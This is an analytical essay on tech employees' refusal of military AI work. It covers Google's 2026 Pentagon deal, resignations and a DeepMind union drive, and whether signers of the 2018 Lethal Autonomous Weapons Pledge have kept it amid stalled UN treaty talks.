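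Another objection is that elected governments, not engineers, should decide how a country defends itself. Voters can remove a president but not the staff of a technology company. This is a strong argument against sabotage, and a fairly strong one against a small minority of employees setting policy for a whole firm. It is weaker against people who decline to take part, because the government can still hire someone else. However, the easier the refusers are to replace, the less their refusal changes.

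In ICRAC's letter, academics also made a democratic argument: Google had entered military work without public debate, and its responsibilities should reflect that its users live all over the world. "All lawful use" terms leave the limits to the law, as a believer in democratic control might want, but a DeepMind researcher complained to Beatrice Nolan that adequate laws on AI surveillance do not yet exist.

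Finally, refusal could help rival states whose engineers have less freedom to say no. Walker made a mild version of this argument in the memo, writing that engagement with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", as *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026) reported. The academics' answer was an international treaty against autonomous weapons, which would help only if rivals signed it and complied.

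A better reply is that people who refuse particular uses can still do a great deal of defence work. Google's 2018 principles allowed cybersecurity and search and rescue, and Anthropic objected to two uses but not to having the military as a customer. This reply would be much weaker if weapons without human oversight turned out to be decisively better than weapons with it. Someone who expects that has a serious reason not to join a refusal.

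### What gives workers leverage, and what removes it

The number of signers helped the 2018 protest. The 2026 letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures, a quarter as many as the Maven letter, although Google had more than doubled in size. The signers made up roughly half a percent of the workforce, compared with 5% in 2018. Some employees did not know about the letter or the deal because Google never clearly told them about the negotiations.

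Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, gave Beatrice Nolan two explanations for the decline. She said that layoffs and cost-cutting have made technology workers less secure in their jobs, and that Google learned from the Maven protest to restrict internal communication. It closed many mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise.

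Protest has also become riskier. In April 2024 Google fired workers involved in a campaign against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. The campaigners told Fortune (2024) that in three years they had "yet to hear from a single executive". In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* reports that Microsoft dismissed Hossam Nasr, who had organised against its work for the Israeli military, the day after he held a vigil on its campus in October 2024.

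Scarce skills give employees more leverage. Leading AI researchers are hard to replace, and Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that managers at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, worry greatly about losing them. The laboratory has not had layoffs in years. Employees there want to organise now, before automation makes them replaceable too. But scarcity does not guarantee influence. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, campaigned against the Pentagon deal for two months before it was signed and later resigned.

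### The resignations and the union drive

Other employees left over the deal. René Mayrhofer, a Google director, resigned in June 2026 over the Pentagon contracts. *"Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass"* (Collins, 2026) reported that the decision to resign had become "unavoidable".

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, had been working on ways to route electricity more efficiently. Liguori used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after news of the deal broke, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Liguori formally resigned on 20 October. Liguori also objected to Project Nimbus, and had earlier tried to raise it with colleagues and managers.

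Liguori then spoke publicly despite a contract that barred staff for life from disparaging the company. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that in early November a Google executive told UK employees the company would not enforce the clause against former staff who criticised it. Google kept its military contracts, but this concession makes it safer for the next person who resigns to explain why.

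Liguori had also supported a union drive that began at DeepMind's London office after Google changed its principles in February 2025. The organisers want Google to withdraw from its agreements with the US and Israeli militaries, and they want a negotiated right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Such a right would protect people like the Group of Nine, who could rely only on their managers' goodwill.

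A right to refuse work would be harder to use under a contract like the one Google signed in April. An engineer can refuse to build a targeting system, but an employee who improves a general-purpose model may never learn that the Pentagon has used it for targeting. To be of much use to these employees, the right would have to cover work on the model itself or come with a duty for the company to disclose how customers use it.

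After talks about voluntary recognition failed, the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that handles such disputes, on 12 November 2026 to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. WIRED saw the application, and Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026) summarises its report. About 1,000 staff would qualify, or 1,200 according to Steinhorn. DeepMind said that it respected employees' right to decide and had acted in good faith. Separately, Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices after a change in the law (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

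Winning the ballot would not by itself secure the right to refuse. DeepMind says staff may bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts or technologies they work on. It has a legal basis for this, because compulsory union recognition in Britain normally covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to more. The unions would probably have to win the ethical clause through pressure, including the threat that scarce researchers might leave. On 1 December Steinhorn reported that the vote was expected soon, but it still had no public date.

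## What does the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge forbid, and have its signatories kept it?

The head of Google DeepMind and Google's chief scientist both signed the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge in 2018, publicly promising to refuse work on such weapons. Nobody has shown that they or any other leading signer worked on one. But under a deal signed in April 2026, Google supplies the Pentagon with AI on terms that do not reliably rule out such weapons. Elon Musk also signed the pledge, and two of his companies have entered a contest to build autonomous drone swarms. Whether these signers have kept their word depends largely on what it means to "support" a weapon.

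### What signers promised

The text on the Future of Life Institute's website gives two reasons for refusing. The moral one is that a machine should never decide to take a human life, because other people, or nobody, would be culpable for the death. The strategic one is that these weapons would make killing easier, less risky and harder to trace. A single group could start an arms race that governments lack the tools to manage.

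A signer moved only by fear of an arms race may feel less bound by the pledge once the race is under way, while one who accepts the moral argument has grounds to refuse even if every army buys such weapons.

Signers also call on governments to create "strong international norms, regulations and laws" against the weapons. Until these exist, signers promise not to take part in or support the weapons' development, manufacture, trade or use.

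*Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), from the US defence information service DSIAC, reports that the pledge was the first time those involved had promised individually not to develop the technology, and that earlier letters had called on the UN to consider new rules. The Future of Life Institute had organised a letter from AI and robotics researchers in 2015, and another in 2017 from technology companies to the UN convention that covers such weapons. The 2015 letter has attracted more signatures than the pledge, with 34,378 names listed in the institute's *FLI Open Letters*, compared with 5,218 on the pledge's own page on the institute's website in April 2026.

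Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced the pledge on 18 July 2018 at a large AI conference in Stockholm. *About the LAWS Pledge* (Conn, 2018) reported that more than 160 organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries had signed by then. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation. Its co-founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman signed as individuals, as did Musk, Jeff Dean (then head of Google's AI research) and the academics Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. So did dozens of less famous engineers and scientists at Google and DeepMind.

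### What counts as support?

Conn's test is whether a human makes the final decision to kill. This excludes drones under human control, and the definition also excludes systems that only defend against other weapons. Conn's test would also have excluded Project Maven as Google described it, because a human reviewed the images that the software flagged. So a Google engineer could have signed the pledge in July 2018 and, without breaking it, kept working on Maven until the contract ended.

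The pledge does not define "support" and, unlike the Never Again pledge, does not prescribe any step such as resigning. Three cases show how much room this leaves for interpretation.

The pledge plainly forbids engineers from building a targeting system that chooses people and fires at them without approval, but permits one in which an officer approves every strike. A system that needs an officer's approval today but could fire alone after a change of settings is harder to judge. Its engineer has done nearly all the work of developing an autonomous weapon, so a signer who took the promise seriously would probably refuse to build it unless the approval step was hard to remove.

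Companies can also divide such a system into parts. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions for drones. It would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting. OpenAI has not signed the pledge. An engineer who had signed could fairly say that translating speech is not targeting, but would find it hard to deny having supported the finished swarm if it could pick out and attack people by itself.

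A researcher who improves a general-purpose model that the employer sells to a military has a different problem, because the researcher may never see the event that would make the pledge apply. If "support" means intending to help, this researcher has kept the pledge. If it means making any contribution at all, hardly anyone in AI has kept it, because chip designers and people who write open-source software contribute too. It seems more sensible to ask what the researcher knows. Someone who has good reason to expect that a customer will use the model in autonomous weapons, and who keeps improving it for that customer, is supporting those weapons in the ordinary sense of the word.

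Owning shares in the employer is the weakest case of "support", because someone who buys shares from another investor gives the company no new money, and a small shareholder has almost no say in its contracts. New investment is a stronger case. Vy Capital and several other investment firms signed the pledge, and they don't build anything themselves, so their promise would mean very little if "support" did not cover funding a company that makes the weapons. The same reasoning would apply to a founder with enough shares to control what the company does.

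### Did signing cost anything?

One criticism of the pledge is that many signatories gave up nothing by signing, because they didn't build weapons. The organisations on the list include the Sisters of St. Francis and the California Transhumanist Party, which were both unlikely to be asked to build autonomous weapons.

Even Google's scientists gave up little at the time, because their employer already refused the work they were promising to refuse. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis obtained a promise that the laboratory's AI would never be used for military purposes, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025). Google had also ruled out AI for weapons in its company principles six weeks before the pledge appeared.

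Some signatories gave up a possible market. Clearpath Robotics, which makes autonomous machines, signed the pledge. Lucid also signed, and went further by saying it would not allow any use of its AI for weaponry.

The better answer to the complaint is that people make promises about the future partly because they do not know how hard they will be to keep. In 2018 a technology company generally had to take on a special project to enter the weapons business. By 2026 a military could use a general-purpose model, so people who had never thought of themselves as arms suppliers might have become suppliers. Google had by then dropped its rule against weapons, but it could not release its employees from promises they had made themselves, and those promises had become harder to keep.

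### Turner's campaign inside Google

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to get the most senior signers to keep the pledge. Turner recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that the campaign began in January 2026 as an objection to Google selling cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security. It broadened when the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use" terms.

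Turner doubted that another mass petition, or even the resignation of a hundred ordinary engineers, would move Google, but he thought losing one person who was very hard to replace might. Dean had joined as roughly the company's 30th employee and now co-led Gemini, its main AI project. Turner also believed that the 2018 pledge already obliged Dean to leave if Google signed, so Dean did not need to make a new commitment.

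Turner organised a petition asking Dean to fight the deal, and about 250 employees in DeepMind and Google's research division signed it. In March, with Turner's encouragement, Dean signed the court brief in support of Anthropic. Turner gives him credit for breaking with the company line, which other senior executives did not do. The two then met for lunch. Turner proposed that Dean head a body to review military contracts, but Dean did not take up the idea.

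The review body was part of a 25-page proposal by Turner. Its contract terms ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, but allowed uses such as missile defence. The chief scientist would choose the reviewers. Google's leaders could overrule them, but a yearly report to the company's AI staff would disclose any such decision. Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Some of their junior colleagues looked at it, but the senior staff never answered Turner. Google signed the deal a few weeks later, and Turner left on 9 June.

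Signers outside Google also disappointed Turner. He writes that Russell agreed on stage at a conference to push the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell helps lead, to back AI companies against government coercion. Russell also promised to poll its members, but neither a statement of support nor the poll appeared. This did not break the weapons pledge, because signers promised only to keep out of certain work, not to speak up about other people's contracts.

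### Should the signers who stayed have left?

Turner argues that a signer who works at Google has three honest options: explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, explain why they no longer hold to it, or quit. He says Google is building the best AI it can and supplying it to a military that wants autonomous weapons, and has given up its power to restrict how that military uses it. He concludes that people who keep building the model are supporting those weapons, even if they never find out what the Pentagon does with it. He adds that signers who stay and say nothing teach companies and governments to ignore such pledges, which will make future ones less effective.

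The demand for an explanation is the most convincing part of this, because it holds whatever "support" means. The signers made their promise in public so that others would take it seriously. If they can explain well how their promise fits the deal, they lose little by doing so.

The claim that staying amounts to support is more open to dispute. A company can permit a use without supporting it, just as one that sells trucks to an army does not support everything the army may lawfully do with them. Google could also point to its contract's wording on autonomous weapons and say that such weapons are not part of what it is selling. This defence is strongest when the forbidden use is unlikely, but the customer had just punished Anthropic for insisting on a firm restriction against that use, and Google had settled for weaker wording.

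Signers can also argue that they do more good by staying, because if everyone with scruples about autonomous weapons leaves, people without such scruples will make the decisions. Hassabis told his biographer that he wanted a seat "at the table" when safety issues came up. Turner replies that Hassabis's presence there did not lead to a single binding term in the clearest test Google is likely to face.

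There is some evidence that ethical concerns still influence Google's decisions. The company had advanced in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarms, but told the government on 11 February 2026 that it was dropping out. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of resources. A spokesperson said it wanted to focus on work "where our models are most effective", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*.

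If the review was the real reason, Google turned down work very close to what the pledge forbids. There is no public evidence of whether any signer influenced the decision. Turner welcomed the withdrawal but pointed out that reviewers can stop a drone contract only because they can see that it concerns drones. Under the April deal, the Pentagon need not tell Google what it uses Gemini for, so there may be nothing to review. This seems right, and it means influence inside the company now matters most before it signs a broad contract. Those who argue for staying would also have a stronger case if they said what would make them leave.

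Turner infers that Dean never threatened to resign, because a threat would have won at least some binding terms. He admits that this is a guess. Google might have preferred losing Dean to angering the government. Turner also accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposed terms, in which case Google could have kept to them only by walking away.

### Hassabis, Dean and Musk

Hassabis helped announce Google's removal of the weapons exclusion from its principles. Shortly afterwards, in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), he said he still did not think "we should have lethal autonomous weapons", but that "some countries are building them". He argued that capable models were now widely available and that Western democratic values were under threat. Two months later he told Perrigo that "nothing's changed about our principles", and that the fundamental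 principle was that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. In March 2026 he was reportedly comfortable with Google's position on military work, and TechSpot reports that he defended helping elected governments with cybersecurity and biosecurity.

Hassabis does not renounce the pledge in either interview, and cybersecurity is well outside its scope. But someone who wishes that nobody had autonomous weapons could still help to build them because a rival is doing so. Someone who weighs benefits against harms could also approve a weapon that the pledge forbids regardless of its benefits. Hassabis gave both interviews a year before the Pentagon deal, so they cannot explain how he reconciles the deal with the pledge. Whether he has broken his promise depends on what counts as support. There is no sign that he has worked directly on a weapon, but he may have broken it if support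 includes knowingly leading the development of a model for a customer that may use it in one.

Dean left Google in August 2026, after 27 years, to found a company called Discovery Loop. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reports that Dean spoke of having more freedom to pursue scientific discovery, even at some cost to the company's financial interests. Google is investing in the new company and will provide it with cloud computing. In the same reshuffle, Hassabis gave up running DeepMind day to day and became its chairman.

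Turner praised Dean for honouring the pledge but acknowledged that no public information tied his departure to the Pentagon deal. Dean's work on Gemini ended, along with any support it gave. But he stayed for three months after Google signed the deal, and if he left for other reasons, his departure is not evidence that the pledge influenced him.

Musk's position is harder to reconcile with the pledge. Fortune (2018) named him as a board member of the Future of Life Institute, so he was close to the campaign from the beginning. In February 2026, days after Google quit the drone contest, Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were competing in it. The article also noted that Musk had once argued against making "new tools for killing people". xAI also accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" terms before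 Google did.

Musk runs these companies, so he cannot say, as an employee might, that someone else chose the work. Whether he has broken the pledge depends on what the drones would be able to do. The Next Web describes a system that turns spoken words such as "left" into digital instructions. The institute's definition covers a swarm that chooses its own human targets, but not one that flies itself and attacks people only on a commander's order. The public reports do not make clear which of these the Pentagon wants.

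### The missing law

The signers intended their pledge as a substitute for a law. No such law has been passed yet, and its absence matters more under contracts that permit "all lawful use."

Governments have mainly discussed a treaty under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. When the pledge appeared, 26 countries supported some form of ban, and the organisers hoped the signatures would encourage others to join them. But decisions under the convention require consensus, so a single country can block them.

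In November 2026 the convention's members met in Geneva for a review conference. Løvold (2026), who wants a treaty, describes it in detail in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Russia and the United States weakened the text over several days. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still committed countries to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three they were gone. The countries agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding.

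*States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (Reuters, 2026) described the result as an agreement to hold talks with a target date, while *Killer robots* (Foulkes, 2026) described it as a failure to deliver binding rules. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second matters more to anyone waiting for a law to replace the pledge, because Russia or the United States can veto whatever the new talks produce. Tegmark called the outcome "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. Løvold concludes that countries serious about binding rules will have to negotiate them outside the convention.
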